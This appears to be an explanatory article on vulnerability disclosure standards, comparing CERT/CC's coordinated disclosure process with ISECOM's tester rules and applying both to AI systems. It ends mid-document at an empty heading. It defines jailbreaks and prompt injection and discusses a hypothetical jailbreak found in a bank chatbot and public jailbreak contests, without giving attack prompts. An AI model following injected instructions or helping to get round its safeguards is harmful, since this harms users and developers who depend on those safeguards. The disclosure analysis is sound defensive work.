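# Standards for disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems: ISECOM, CERT and developers' house rules

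## What vulnerability disclosure is and who takes part

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security weakness in a computer system, usually first the organisation that makes the system, then the people who run it, and at some point the public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988. Its 2017 guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The cause can be a programming mistake, a design decision, a wrong setting or an unexpected interaction between systems. The practice developed around ordinary software, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted much of its vocabulary.

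Users, attackers and vendors have conflicting interests in information about a vulnerability. Users need it to protect themselves, for instance by switching off an exposed service, but attackers can exploit the same information. ENISA's *Good Practice Guide on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), a study by the European Union's network security agency, reports that when Shellshock, a vulnerability in a program on many Unix and Linux machines, became public in 2014, attackers began within hours to use it to build networks of hijacked computers. The vendor, the organisation responsible for the product, needs time to find the cause and to write and test a repair (a patch), and would often rather avoid the bad press. Users can remain at risk even after a patch is released, because many install it late or never, and by then the details are public. CERT/CC calls disclosure a "wicked problem", one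 whose requirements are incomplete, contradictory and changing, and sees no optimal formula for minimising the harm.

### The finder's choices

The person or group that discovers a vulnerability, called the finder, may choose to tell no one, which is known as non-disclosure. Vendors sometimes enforce this silence with non-disclosure agreements, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* notes. The best argument for silence is that attackers who don't know about a vulnerability must first discover it, and each additional person who knows might leak it. But this argument depends on nobody else finding the same vulnerability, which neither the finder nor the vendor can check. Shepherd (2003), in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, added that silence leaves administrators without a defence and removes the vendor's motive to fix the problem quickly. Criminals also practise non-disclosure, and intelligence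 services sometimes keep vulnerabilities secret for their own use. Evidence on the effects of silence is scarce because hidden vulnerabilities leave no public record.

Under full disclosure, finders publish all the details they have about a vulnerability, typically including proof-of-concept code, a program that demonstrates the attack. The vendor learns of the vulnerability slightly before publication, at the same moment, or from the publication. According to ENISA, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and prominent defender of the practice, argued that secrecy rests on two false assumptions: that attackers do not already know of the vulnerability, and that vendors will spend money on a fix without public pressure. Published details also let administrators test which machines are exposed and whether the patch works, and let other researchers confirm the finding.

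The main objection to full disclosure is that it arms unskilled attackers. Shepherd granted that talented intruders may already know about a given hole, but the much larger number who only run other people's tools do not. Hasan Cavusoglu and colleagues, whom ENISA cites against Schneier, object that immediate publication also punishes vendors who would have patched promptly.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a vulnerability privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. Its strongest justification is that users learn of the danger together with something they can do about it. In CERT/CC's view, a warning without a remedy can leave attackers ahead until one exists. The drawback is that users run a risk they don't know about in the meantime. Finders therefore commonly reserve the right to publish if the vendor stops responding, and they publish sooner if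 attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. Shepherd pointed out that where nothing obliges anyone to publish, a vendor can delay disclosure indefinitely by not finishing the patch.

CERT/CC also describes two intermediate forms. In private disclosure, the vendor warns only its own customers. This protects everyone if the vendor can reach them all, but it is often impractical for widely used or open-source software. In limited disclosure, the public learns that a problem exists and how to reduce the risk, but the technical details are withheld long enough for people to install a fix.

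An expert interviewed by ENISA thought finders and vendors were both right "in terms of their own worst case scenario", which seems to explain why their quarrel has lasted. The effect of secrecy depends largely on who the attackers are. It slows down opportunistic attackers, who rely heavily on published information. Attackers with a particular target in mind often have their own stock of vulnerabilities, in which case secrecy mostly keeps the defenders ignorant. Because opportunistic attacks are also far easier to count than targeted ones, ENISA concluded that anyone without good data on targeted attacks will lean towards longer secrecy, whether or not it is safer.

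### Roles and instruments

CERT/CC distinguishes five roles: finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. The reporter notifies the vendor and is often the same person as the finder. The vendor created or maintains the product. The deployer runs it and has to install the patch or take another protective step. The coordinator is a third party that passes information between the others and helps arrange publication. Finders turn to a coordinator when a vendor does not answer, when they disagree with the vendor about whether the problem is real, or when it seems to affect several vendors' products. One organisation can hold more than one role. A cloud provider that runs its own software is both vendor and deployer, and can usually fix a fault for most customers without waiting for them to act.

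Vulnerability disclosure concerns newly discovered weaknesses. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes it from notification, in which researchers look for machines that still have a known vulnerability and try to warn the owners. The paper concludes that coordinated disclosure has mostly worked, with difficulties when many parties have to take part.

Embargoes and the CVE list feature in almost every case. An embargo is an agreed period during which those who know of a finding keep it from the public. A leak becomes more likely the longer the embargo lasts and the more people know. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability one identifier, so that a patch, a warning and a news story can all refer to the same vulnerability. Some vendors are authorized to assign these identifiers themselves, and everyone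 else applies to the CVE Program.

A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) is an organisation's published statement of how to report a vulnerability, what testing it permits and what the finder can expect in return. For example, OASIS, a standards body, asks researchers to avoid privacy violations and disruption, and to keep a finding confidential for 45 days or until OASIS has resolved it. If OASIS cannot or will not offer a timetable by then, the finder may publish.

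A bug bounty programme pays finders for accepted reports, on the vendor's terms. GCVE, an initiative for numbering vulnerabilities, expects participants to keep to the programme's scope and rules. ENISA worried that bounties, together with a growing market in unpatched vulnerabilities, would lead finders to expect money for every discovery.

### From the Morris worm to "coordinated" disclosure

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, began to spread from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that within hours it had hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet. An internal memo to the head of DARPA, the US defence research agency, called for a round-the-clock team, and Communications of the ACM dates the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team to 14 November. DARPA (1988)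 announced the team a month later. It was to put experts and affected users in touch quickly during an emergency, and to serve as a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities. DARPA reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in house.

When Scott Chasin founded the public mailing list Bugtraq in 1993, knowledge of security holes still circulated mostly among small groups of hackers, engineers and security professionals. README's *From subversives to CEOs* places Bugtraq at the center of the full disclosure movement. The list's welcome message (1995) promised detailed discussion of Unix security holes, including how to exploit and repair them.

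Finders then began to write down their own terms. Russ Cooper, who moderated the NTBugtraq mailing list, set out a policy in 1999 under which he would delay publication by at most 14 days. The pseudonymous hacker Rain Forest Puppy wrote a policy that let finders publish if a vendor had not replied for more than five working days. Shepherd thought this limit too short, but OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, still lists the policy among the models for its own.

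The disagreement became a public quarrel in 2001, after a series of worms that included Code Red and Nimda. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, put the damage in the billions of dollars in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) and argued that the security community had supplied the blueprints. He wrote that every one of the worms used vulnerabilities for which others had widely published step-by-step instructions (passage reproduced in a University of Fribourg archive). *Killing the Messenger*, an eWeek editorial, replied that Microsoft was blaming others for its own mistakes.

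Shepherd noted that patches against these worms had existed beforehand, in some cases for as long as a year, and that the published attack code had evidently not prompted administrators to install them. This was awkward for defenders of full disclosure, but it could also be used against the vendors, since it shows how little a patch achieves on its own.

Attempts to set a common rule followed. Christey and Wysopal (2002) submitted a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. According to Shepherd's summary, the draft gave a vendor 7 days to reproduce the problem and 30 days to fix it, with extensions for vendors acting in good faith. It also suggested a grace period between the first announcement and the release of full details. The draft expired in August 2002 without becoming a standard.

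In July 2002, some subscribers who felt that Bugtraq had changed for the worse announced an unmoderated rival in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002). Finders had some cause for impatience, because most of the vendors who disliked the new list had no established process for security reports, or even an email address to receive them, according to a later account in the University of Fribourg archive.

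The Slammer worm of January 2003 hardened positions on disclosure. It exploited a vulnerability in Microsoft's database software that the security firm NGSSoftware had demonstrated in July 2002. Microsoft had already released a patch by then, so the firm had followed the widely recommended practice of waiting for a patch before disclosing a vulnerability. Redmond Channel Partner's *Three Cheers for Disclosure* (2005) recounts that, after broad criticism, NGSSoftware decided to withhold details for a time even once a patch was out. Coombs (2003), in *Response to David Litchfield on Responsible Disclosure and Infosec Research*, begged it not to, arguing that analyzing old mistakes in secret guarantees that others will repeat them.

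The Organization for Internet Safety tried to settle the procedure. Fisher (2003), in *OIS Tackles Vulnerability Reporting*, described it as an independent group of security experts who hoped that their document would become a de facto standard. Its guidelines, which ENISA cites in a version of 2004, divide the work into five steps:

- discovery, when the finder identifies the weakness;
- notification, when the finder tells the vendor;
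- investigation, when the vendor checks the report;
- resolution, when the vendor develops a remedy;
- release, when the information goes to the public.

CERT/CC's current list of phases follows much the same order and adds deployment, which means installing the fix on working systems. According to a report in the University of Fribourg archive, security professionals at a Stanford law school conference in November 2003 agreed that vendors should be told first and have at least some time to produce a patch, but disagreed about whether researchers should release proof-of-concept code.

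People used to call the compromise "responsible disclosure", but vendors called finders irresponsible for publishing without a patch, and finders called vendors irresponsible for leaving holes open for months. CERT/CC and many other organisations therefore prefer "coordinated", which describes what the parties do without judging them. Some people continued to support full disclosure. SecurityFocus' *BugTraq Shutdown* (2021) announced the end of the original list after a series of corporate takeovers, and in August 2026 the researcher Jonathan Brossard revived it at the DEF CON hacker conference, according to a press release from Bugtraq (2026).

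### AI systems and the two institutions

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks. Developers train such models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse, and the attacker is usually the person typing. In a prompt injection, the person typing is usually the victim of an attacker who places text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction.

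CERT/CC expects AI systems to have all the traditional problems of software, plus others that come from training data, the models themselves and the way people use them. It also doubts that the vendor will always be best suited to fix these problems.

The Institute for Security and Open Methodologies (ISECOM), a non-profit organisation, publishes a security testing manual that includes rules of conduct for testers hired by a system's owner. CERT/CC's guidance covers what happens to a report once anyone, hired or not, has a finding. CERT/CC presents this guidance as advice from experience and claims no authority to impose it. A tester who has followed ISECOM's rules may still face the questions that CERT/CC addresses. For example, if a consultant finds a weakness in a product that thousands of other organisations also run, somebody has to decide whether and when to tell them.

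## ISECOM's rules for testers hired by the owner of a system

Companies can test their defences by paying outsiders to attack them. In such a penetration test, the tester tries to get past the client's security and reports how far they got. The work needs rules because the same actions would be a crime in many countries without the owner's consent, and because the tester ends up with a list of the client's worst weaknesses.

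According to ISECOM, Pete Herzog founded the organization in 2001 and still directs it from Catalonia. ISECOM calls itself a research institute, not a consulting firm, and says that partnerships, subscriptions, certifications and licensing fund its work, so part of its income comes from the testers who follow its rules. Its main publication, the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM), first appeared in December 2000. The manual lists what a tester should examine and how to report it, so that clients can compare tests. *OSSTMM 2.1* (Herzog, 2003) divides the work into six areas, which range from internet systems and telephones to locks and alarms. A tester might check which services a company's servers expose, try to crack passwords, and see whether staff give away information over the telephone.

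Albrecht and Jensen (2020), in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, want the profession to abandon the manual, but they document its spread. In a 2015 survey they cite, 10 of 32 penetration testing firms named it as an influence on their methods, and the US standards institute NIST has called it widely used. Testers also consulted it for its rules of conduct. When someone on a mailing list asked what limits people normally put on a penetration test, Ivaldi (2006), a contributor to the manual, referred them to the rules in version 2.1.

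### The rules of engagement in version 2.1

The 2003 rules bind ISECOM's partners and anyone who publicly claims to use the manual. A tester who breaks them may lose the right to put ISECOM's seal on test results, and a partner may lose the partnership. Any stronger penalty has to come from the client's contract or the law.

Herzog forbids testing any network without explicit written permission from "the appropriate authority". Testers need this permission even to check for possibly vulnerable services while preparing an estimate, so a firm may not probe a company uninvited and use the results to win its business. The contract must define the scope, meaning what the tester may test, before the tester verifies any vulnerable service. It must also give specific permission for riskier methods, such as trying to knock a service offline or deceive employees. Testers may not try to deceive the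 client's customers or business partners.

Herzog's glossary distinguishes a "client", who has a non-disclosure agreement with the tester, from a "customer", who has none, but the tester must keep both parties' information and test results confidential. Testers may not name past clients in advertising, even if the client agrees. They must send the report over channels that are confidential from end to end. Their duty of confidentiality has no expiry date, unlike the confidentiality that OASIS asks of finders.

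The tester must tell the customer at once, without waiting for the final report, about breaches, vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit often, vulnerabilities that give full and untraceable access, and anything that may put lives at immediate risk. The warning must come with a practical solution. Herzog names only the customer as a recipient, even when lives are at risk, although the people in danger could well be someone else's customers.

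The final report must include "all unknowns clearly marked as unknowns" and describe the defences that held as well as those that failed. These requirements protect the client from the common mistake of treating a short list of problems as proof that everything else is safe.

None of the 2003 rules covers publication or warning a vendor. This may be partly because Herzog left the search for unknown vulnerabilities out of the manual. Testers following version 2.1 look for known vulnerabilities, information leaks and departures from law or good practice, and a tester who finds only known vulnerabilities seldom has anything new to tell the vendor. The lack of rules on publication and warning vendors matters more once testers start finding new vulnerabilities.

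### Version 3 and its page on disclosure

ISECOM's *OSSTMM 3* (2010) replaced the testing method almost entirely but kept most of the conduct rules, now numbered from 1 to 42.

| Subject | Version 2.1 (2003) | Version 3 (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Written, from the appropriate authority | Written, from the target's owner or the appropriate authority; the client also waives claims for trespass within the scope |
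| Confidentiality | An ethical duty, with or without a contract | A requirement, with or without a contract |
| Urgent findings | To the customer at once, with a practical solution | The same |
| Solutions in the final report | Mandatory | Optional, but valid and practical if included |
| Unknowns | Marked as unknown | Marked, together with anomalies |
| Naming clients in marketing | Never | With written permission, for the same kind of work |
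| Safety of the public | No general rule | Tester must protect safety, health, welfare and privacy, inside and outside the scope |

ISECOM made solutions optional because a tester often sees too little of the client's environment to propose a proper one. The new rule on public safety appears among the rules for running a test, so it most naturally means that the test itself should not hurt anyone. It could in principle also support a warning to outsiders, but ISECOM does not name any outsider whom a tester should inform.

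The larger change is a separate page, outside the numbered rules, about previously unknown vulnerabilities found during a test. ISECOM begins there with legal and contractual limits. If the tester or the client accepted a licence or non-disclosure agreement that forbids announcing vulnerabilities in a product, the tester may be unable to tell anyone, "perhaps even the manufacturer", without legal risk. The manufacturer's employees and clients may face the same restriction.

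Where no such obstacle exists, ISECOM takes a position close to full disclosure. In its view, the tester "effectively" owns the vulnerability and gains more rights over it by publishing early. Manufacturers have no claim to the information, since the tester does not work for them, and customers should not have to wait for an official fix to protect themselves. ISECOM recommends publishing a protective measure along with the vulnerability, partly because this shows good intentions if the matter reaches a court. A tester who prefers to notify the manufacturer first should allow it "ample time", which ISECOM does not define. ISECOM's one firm limit is that publication must not cause physical harm.

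This page may conflict with rule 8, which requires testers to keep test results confidential, because a vulnerability found in a test is a test result. The two could be reconciled if testers had to stay silent about the client's own systems but could speak about products the client merely uses. ISECOM does not make that distinction, however, and a client's lawyer could rely on the plain wording of rule 8. The page also falls short of a procedure because it sets no deadlines, gives no role to a coordinator, and does not explain how to reach other organisations that run the same product. Version 3 therefore allows some testers to disclose vulnerabilities publicly but does not require anyone to warn the vendor.

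ISECOM still asks people to cite version 3, almost sixteen years later. Version 4 is in active development, and members can read the current draft. Albrecht and Jensen mentioned a members-only draft as early as 2020. According to ISECOM, the new edition will treat AI and machine learning as a separate area of testing, with 15 "Trust Controls" for AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). ISECOM's public overview of its projects includes no separate guidance on disclosure and no finished guidance on AI, and it gives only a contact address for reporting security problems.

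### A jailbreak in a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank hires a tester to examine the chatbot on its website. The bank wrote the chatbot's instructions and connected it to its account system, but another company developed the language model and runs it on its own servers. The bank is the deployer and the model's developer is the vendor. Such a job is realistic, since Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns of hidden vulnerabilities in the AI applications that businesses build for themselves, such as those for customer support and payments. The tester finds a jailbreak and suspects that it would work on the same model elsewhere.

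Permission is more complicated than in an ordinary test because every message the tester sends also goes to the developer's servers. The bank can consent to attacks on its own website, but it may have no right to consent on the developer's behalf. A careful tester would read the developer's terms of use before starting and, if the terms restrict such testing, ask for the developer's permission as well.

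In version 3, ISECOM tells testers to include in the scope whatever the client's assets need to keep working, even things outside the client's control, such as the electricity supply. That definition clearly covers the model. Under version 2.1, whether the model is in scope depends on the contract, and if the contract mentions only "the chatbot", the parties could later disagree about whether the job included the model.

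The tester must report the jailbreak to the bank immediately if it makes the chatbot reveal other customers' balances, because that is a breach. If it makes the chatbot explain how to commit fraud, the jailbreak does not clearly fit any of Herzog's urgent categories and can wait for the final report. As a practical solution in either case, the bank can disconnect the chatbot from the account system, add a filter, or switch the chatbot off. Neither the bank nor the tester can retrain the model, so the best available solution protects the bank but leaves the weakness in place for every other company that uses the model.

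The rule on unknowns is probably the most useful of these rules. The tester does not know whether the bank's own instructions contributed to the failure, or how reliably the jailbreak works, because a language model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that test suites designed for deterministic software, which returns the same output for the same input, fail on AI partly for this reason. ISECOM's version 3 (2010) already described the target of a test as a system that may respond differently to the same input, and its list of testing errors includes answers that change with the time of the question or with how and where the tester asks it. A good report would give the number of attempts and successes, the date and the model version, and would mark as unknown whether the jailbreak works elsewhere. Trying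 it on another bank's chatbot would help settle this, but the tester has no permission to do so.

The report then goes to the bank over an encrypted channel, which satisfies the rules. The developer, the only party able to correct the model, has not been told, and neither have the other companies that use the model or the public. The bank may pass the finding on if its contract with the developer allows, but no rule requires it to. If the jailbreak also works on other developers' models, there are several vendors to notify, and ISECOM provides no procedure for doing so.

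The disclosure page in version 3 gives the tester limited help. The bank has almost certainly accepted the developer's terms of use, and if these forbid publishing vulnerabilities, ISECOM advises that the tester may have to stay silent. If they do not, the page generally prefers full disclosure, except where it might cause physical harm. That preference would cover a jailbreak that makes a chatbot offer absurd discounts, but not one that unlocks help with making a weapon. ISECOM's argument that users should not have to wait for the manufacturer is also weaker for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because users cannot repair it themselves, although a company such as the bank can still add a filter or withdraw its chatbot.

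There is a reasonable case that testers should owe a duty only to the client. Few banks would let a stranger attack their systems if the stranger might later discuss the results with suppliers, and a bank that cancels its test learns nothing from it. This argument is strongest for findings about the bank's own configuration and much weaker for a jailbreak of the underlying model, which the tester can usually describe to the developer without naming the bank or revealing anything about its systems.

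Testing firms have filled part of the gap with policies of their own. SEC Consult says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that it regularly finds vulnerabilities in other companies' products during penetration tests, and that the important information should reach the vendor, the product's customers and the security community. Under cirosec's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the firm agrees a plan with the customer when a customer's project turns up a previously unknown vulnerability. It explicitly recommends the process it follows for its own research, which gives the vendor time for a fix and takes account of the public's need to know. The customer's consent still matters under the cirosec policy, so it makes sense to agree a contract clause before the test that lets the tester report weaknesses in the model to its developer.

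### Public contests

Both versions of the manual ban "public cracking, hacking, and trespass contests" used to promote security assurance when marketing security tests or products. Another rule bans testers from rewarding a client with free services when they fail to break in. Neither version gives a reason, but both rules seem aimed at the mistake of treating a failed attack as proof of security. A system might survive a contest because it is strong, or because the prize was too small to attract the best attackers.

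AI developers sometimes invite the public to jailbreak a model or a new safeguard, often for a prize. ISECOM's ban on using hacking contests to market security products does not bind these developers unless they are ISECOM partners or claim to use its manual, and it would not cover most of these challenges anyway. A chatbot is not a security product, and a developer that runs a challenge to find and fix jailbreaks is testing its model rather than advertising it. The ban comes much closer to covering a developer that sells a safeguard, such as a filter for a model's inputs and outputs, and cites the contest in its sales material as evidence that the filter works.

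A blanket ban on open challenges would be a mistake for AI, because they can attract far more attackers, with more varied ideas, than a bank could hire. ISECOM's reporting rules suggest a better safeguard against misleading claims. A developer that publishes a contest's results could state how many people took part and for how long, report both successful and failed attacks, and list what the contest did not test. The invitation can grant permission and define the scope, so ISECOM's rules on both are easy to meet. Publication is harder to settle, because a developer may require secrecy as a condition of the prize.

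### The critique by Albrecht and Jensen

The most thorough criticism of the manual is of how it measures security. ISECOM's score, the rav, starts from the number of openings in a system: what outsiders can see, where they can get in, and which internal parts trust each other. Protective controls raise the score, while openings and vulnerabilities lower it. There are ten classes of control, each worth a tenth of an opening, and a score of 100 means a perfect balance.

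Albrecht and Jensen object that these things have no common unit. A log file records an intrusion after the fact and a login requirement may prevent one, yet ISECOM counts each as closing a tenth of an opening. Any choice of weights depends on what the owner wants to protect and from whom, and ISECOM deliberately leaves threats out of the calculation. An engineer who wants to improve a poor score has to go back to the original observations. In their example, "telnet is open" (telnet is an old service for remote login) contains more information than the number ISECOM would derive from it.

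Albrecht and Jensen find the same fault in the manual's trust analysis, which ISECOM intends as a factual replacement for judgements about risk. One of its examples scores job applicants. They calculate that a 50-year-old with one fraud conviction would score as being as great a liability as an applicant who lives in a town of 5,000 people alongside 156 of the company's employees. They also criticise the chapter on testing people, which includes a test of what it would take to incite fear and revolt among staff through rumour or psychological abuse, and ask how anyone could run such a test legally.

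They relied on a close reading of the manual and did not measure whether testers who follow it overlook more than others do. That omission hardly matters for the scores, because the weights are arbitrary however good the tester is. They accept that some of the manual's technical advice is sound. ISECOM does not appear to have published a reply, and it still promotes the rav as a way to express an organisation's security in a single number.

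Albrecht and Jensen do not discuss the rules of engagement or the page on disclosure, and their critique does not affect most of the conduct rules, because a tester can get written permission and keep a client's secrets without calculating a rav. It does affect rule 39 of version 3, which requires reports to use only quantitative measures of security, free of subjective interpretation. In the bank's case, a count of successful attempts would satisfy that rule and be useful. But the seriousness of a jailbreak depends mainly on which requests it unlocks and who would want to make them, and ISECOM excludes that kind of judgement about threats.

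## How CERT coordinates a disclosure, step by step

ISECOM's rules offer little more once the bank has the consultant's report on the jailbreak, but CERT/CC's guidance covers what can happen next. CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that everyone who learns of a vulnerability should keep asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when there is nothing more to do and nobody else to tell. A patch or a public warning usually comes partway through.

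CERT/CC also separates a product from an instance of it. Windows 11 is a product, and a particular server running it is an instance. Coordinated disclosure aims to repair products. Finding and patching each vulnerable instance is called vulnerability management, and it mostly begins after publication. In the bank's case, a jailbreak of the underlying model concerns the product, while a careless connection between the chatbot and the account system concerns only the bank's instance. ISECOM did not draw a similar line between a client's secrets and weaknesses in products the client uses.

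### Principles

CERT/CC drew its principles from successful disclosure programmes. The main principle is to reduce harm by helping defenders to act while giving attackers as little advantage as possible. CERT/CC looks for a middle course between publishing everything at once and staying silent forever, because earlier research at Carnegie Mellon found that neither extreme is best for society.

The other principles concern how people treat each other. Vendors should assume that anyone who took the trouble to report a problem means well. All sides should avoid surprising each other, especially about dates. CERT/CC prefers rewarding good behaviour to punishing bad, because finders and vendors do not all share ethics and cannot expect others to follow their rules. After each case, the participants should note what worked and what failed.

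These courtesies have a practical purpose. Finders talk to each other, and CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* warns that a vendor known for treating them badly may learn of its next vulnerability only when the public does. Presuming good faith also carries little risk, since a vendor can check a report without trusting the person who sent it.

### The six phases

Two international standards cover the vendor's part of the work. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's dealings with outsiders, including its disclosure policy and the information it gives users. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor's staff handle a report internally. A vendor can follow one well and the other badly, for example if it has an inviting web page for reports but no engineers assigned to read them.

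CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 30111 and adds phases to match what CERT/CC has seen in practice. It lists the finder and the reporter in one column.

| Phase | Finder or reporter | Vendor | Coordinator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds the vulnerability | | | |
| Reporting | Writes and sends the report | Receives it | Receives it | |
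| Validation and prioritization | | Checks and ranks reports | Checks and ranks reports | Ranks fixes to install |
| Remediation | Confirms the fix | Prepares patches, advice and workarounds | Coordinates the vendors, develops advice and workarounds | |
| Public awareness | Publishes an advisory | Publishes an advisory | Publishes an advisory | Receives the advisory |
| Deployment | | | | Installs the fix or another protection |

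During discovery, the search itself can hurt someone. A demonstration attack on an ordinary computer might just open the calculator program, but one on a car could kill someone. CERT/CC tells finders to work on equipment they have permission to use, preferably in a closed environment without real users or data. A finder who cannot confine the effects of an attack should not try it, and should report what they already have. CERT/CC also urges vendors not to demand non-disclosure agreements, which can stop finders from telling third parties, because such demands discourage many finders from reporting at all.

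CERT/CC also warns organisations commissioning tests that a clean report is no evidence that software is free of vulnerabilities. ISECOM takes a similar position in its rule on unknowns.

According to CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines*, a good report gives the exact version affected, how the finder discovered the problem and with what tools, a proof of concept or instructions for reproducing it, and any planned publication date. CERT/CC recommends contacting the vendor first and turning to a coordinator if the vendor hasn't replied after about two weeks. A coordinator can also help if the danger is national or worldwide, or if the finder wants to stay anonymous.

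Many vendors are not ready for a report. Some are small or new, and others have long engineering experience but only recently connected their products to a network. CERT/CC compares their reaction to the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance. It also warns buyers not to judge a product by how few known vulnerabilities it has, since the vendor may threaten finders with legal action or few people may have looked.

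Validation is a quick check that a report describes a vulnerability and contains enough information to act on. Understanding the cause comes later. The vendor then ranks the valid reports by severity, likelihood of exploitation and possible damage, since it can rarely fix everything at once. CERT/CC developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization to guide these decisions, with separate models for vendors, who choose which patch to write next, and deployers, who choose which to install. Reports often fail at this stage because they omit details or describe a problem the vendor already knows about. If the vendor denies the vulnerability exists, CERT/CC may be able to test the claim independently.

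Language models have put new strain on this phase. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports to open-source projects from researchers who search for vulnerabilities with these models. Maintainers use similar tools to develop fixes and write advisories. Both practices may weaken the case for secrecy, because several people using the same model on the same code could well find the same vulnerability, and a maintainer who pastes an embargoed report into a commercial chatbot shares it with another company.

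In the remediation phase, CERT/CC warns vendors against fixing only the behaviour that the finder's demonstration triggered, because a slightly different attack might still work. The reporter can help by testing the patch before release. Companies build their products from each other's components, so one vendor's patch may not be enough. Everyone who used the faulty component also has to update, and their development schedules may not match.

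The number of conversations grows quickly as more parties join a case. If *N* parties all talk to each other directly, they form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 parties form 10 pairs and 10 parties form 45. CERT/CC used to relay messages between the parties, which made it easy to control who knew what but turned CERT/CC into a bottleneck. It now opens a private message board for each case on a web platform called VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), where finders and vendors can deal with each other directly. This is more efficient, but agreement can be harder to reach, and coordination fails if the platform does. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets out a protocol for cases with many parties, which CERT/CC is developing so that organisations can share cases without depending on one central platform.

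Ideally, the vendor and reporter exchange drafts of their public announcements and publish them on the same day, with the patch. CERT/CC advises against hinting at a vulnerability beforehand ("Don't tease"), because a skilled person who knows which feature contains it can often find it. This advice is in tension with limited disclosure, in which the public learns of a problem but not the technical details. The difference seems to be that limited disclosure gives users something they can do about the problem, rather than just worrying them.

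Deployment begins when a deployer hears about the fix, but some vendors issue no separate security notices and do not always mention the vulnerability in their update notes. The deployer then has to rank the patch against other work, test it, schedule it and install it. Testing matters most where a system must stay available or a bad patch would be hard to undo. CERT/CC suggests installing a patch on some machines first.

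If there is no patch, the only advice left may be to stop using the product. CERT/CC caused controversy in 2004 when it told people to use a different browser. It now asks readers to imagine getting the same advice about their phone, car or bank.

### How CERT/CC runs a case, and its 45-day deadline

CERT/CC usually answers a request for help within 24 to 48 hours. It tends to decline reports that have a low severity score, concern software with few users, or lack a proof of concept or a proposed patch. It also declines finders who only want a CVE identifier. A finder it declines should still try the vendor. If that fails, CERT/CC accepts that the finder may publish alone, ideally with enough information for users to protect themselves but without a complete working attack.

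If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the vendor and plans a publication date. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test the patch and warn the companies that build on its product. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to alert those companies itself, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes anyway. CERT/CC normally shows the vendor and the reporter a draft of its advisory, called a Vulnerability Note, one to two weeks before publication. The vendor may add a statement, which CERT/CC publishes word for word even if it contradicts the note.

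Reporters accept that CERT/CC decides how to coordinate the disclosure and what to publish on its website. But CERT/CC, like ISECOM, considers the reporter the owner of the information, free to publish it at any time, so the embargo depends on the reporter's continued willingness to keep it.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the default disclosure date at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule on the Bugtraq mailing list in almost the same words, effective 9 October 2000, and it still applied in 2026. The policy counts the 45 days from the initial report, but CERT/CC's description of its procedure counts them from its first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference is small if CERT/CC forwards reports quickly, as it intends.

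CERT/CC admits that 45 days can be tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would speed up repairs. It rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix because, in its experience, finders then feel they have to publish on their own, often with a working exploit, to force the vendor to act. Because this argument is about how finders behave, it would hold even if secrecy were better for users in a particular case.

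Several circumstances can shorten the embargo:

- attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability or are known to have found it;
- the vendor does not respond, acts in bad faith or denies the problem;
- all known users have already installed the fix.

CERT/CC may wait longer if a vendor is making honest progress or if new information emerges late. It also allows more time for changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

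CERT/CC is less clear about severe vulnerabilities. Under its policy, it will probably publish sooner if a threat is especially serious. *Disclosure Timing* lists severe impact, particularly on safety-critical systems, as a reason to delay publication. Both can make sense, since early publication helps users who can protect themselves and delay helps those who can't. But a vendor with a very dangerous vulnerability can't tell from the guidance whether CERT/CC is likely to publish early or delay.

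Ninety days is the other common deadline. CERT/CC describes 45 to 90 days as the normal range for publication and treats any figure as a starting point for negotiation. A 90-day limit gives vendors more time to test a patch and deal with suppliers, but it leaves users unknowingly exposed for twice as long as a 45-day limit. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, chose 60 days for vulnerabilities its own researchers find, and may extend this by 30 days in special circumstances. The 60 days start when HiddenLayer discovers the vulnerability or receives a written report of it, so the vendor has less time if HiddenLayer doesn't notify it immediately.

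An embargo binds only those who agreed to it, so it doesn't stop attackers or another finder who notices the same vulnerability. During an embargo, CERT/CC may also tell other vendors about the vulnerability, including some whose products are not affected, as well as outside experts, its own sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.

### A model of possible histories

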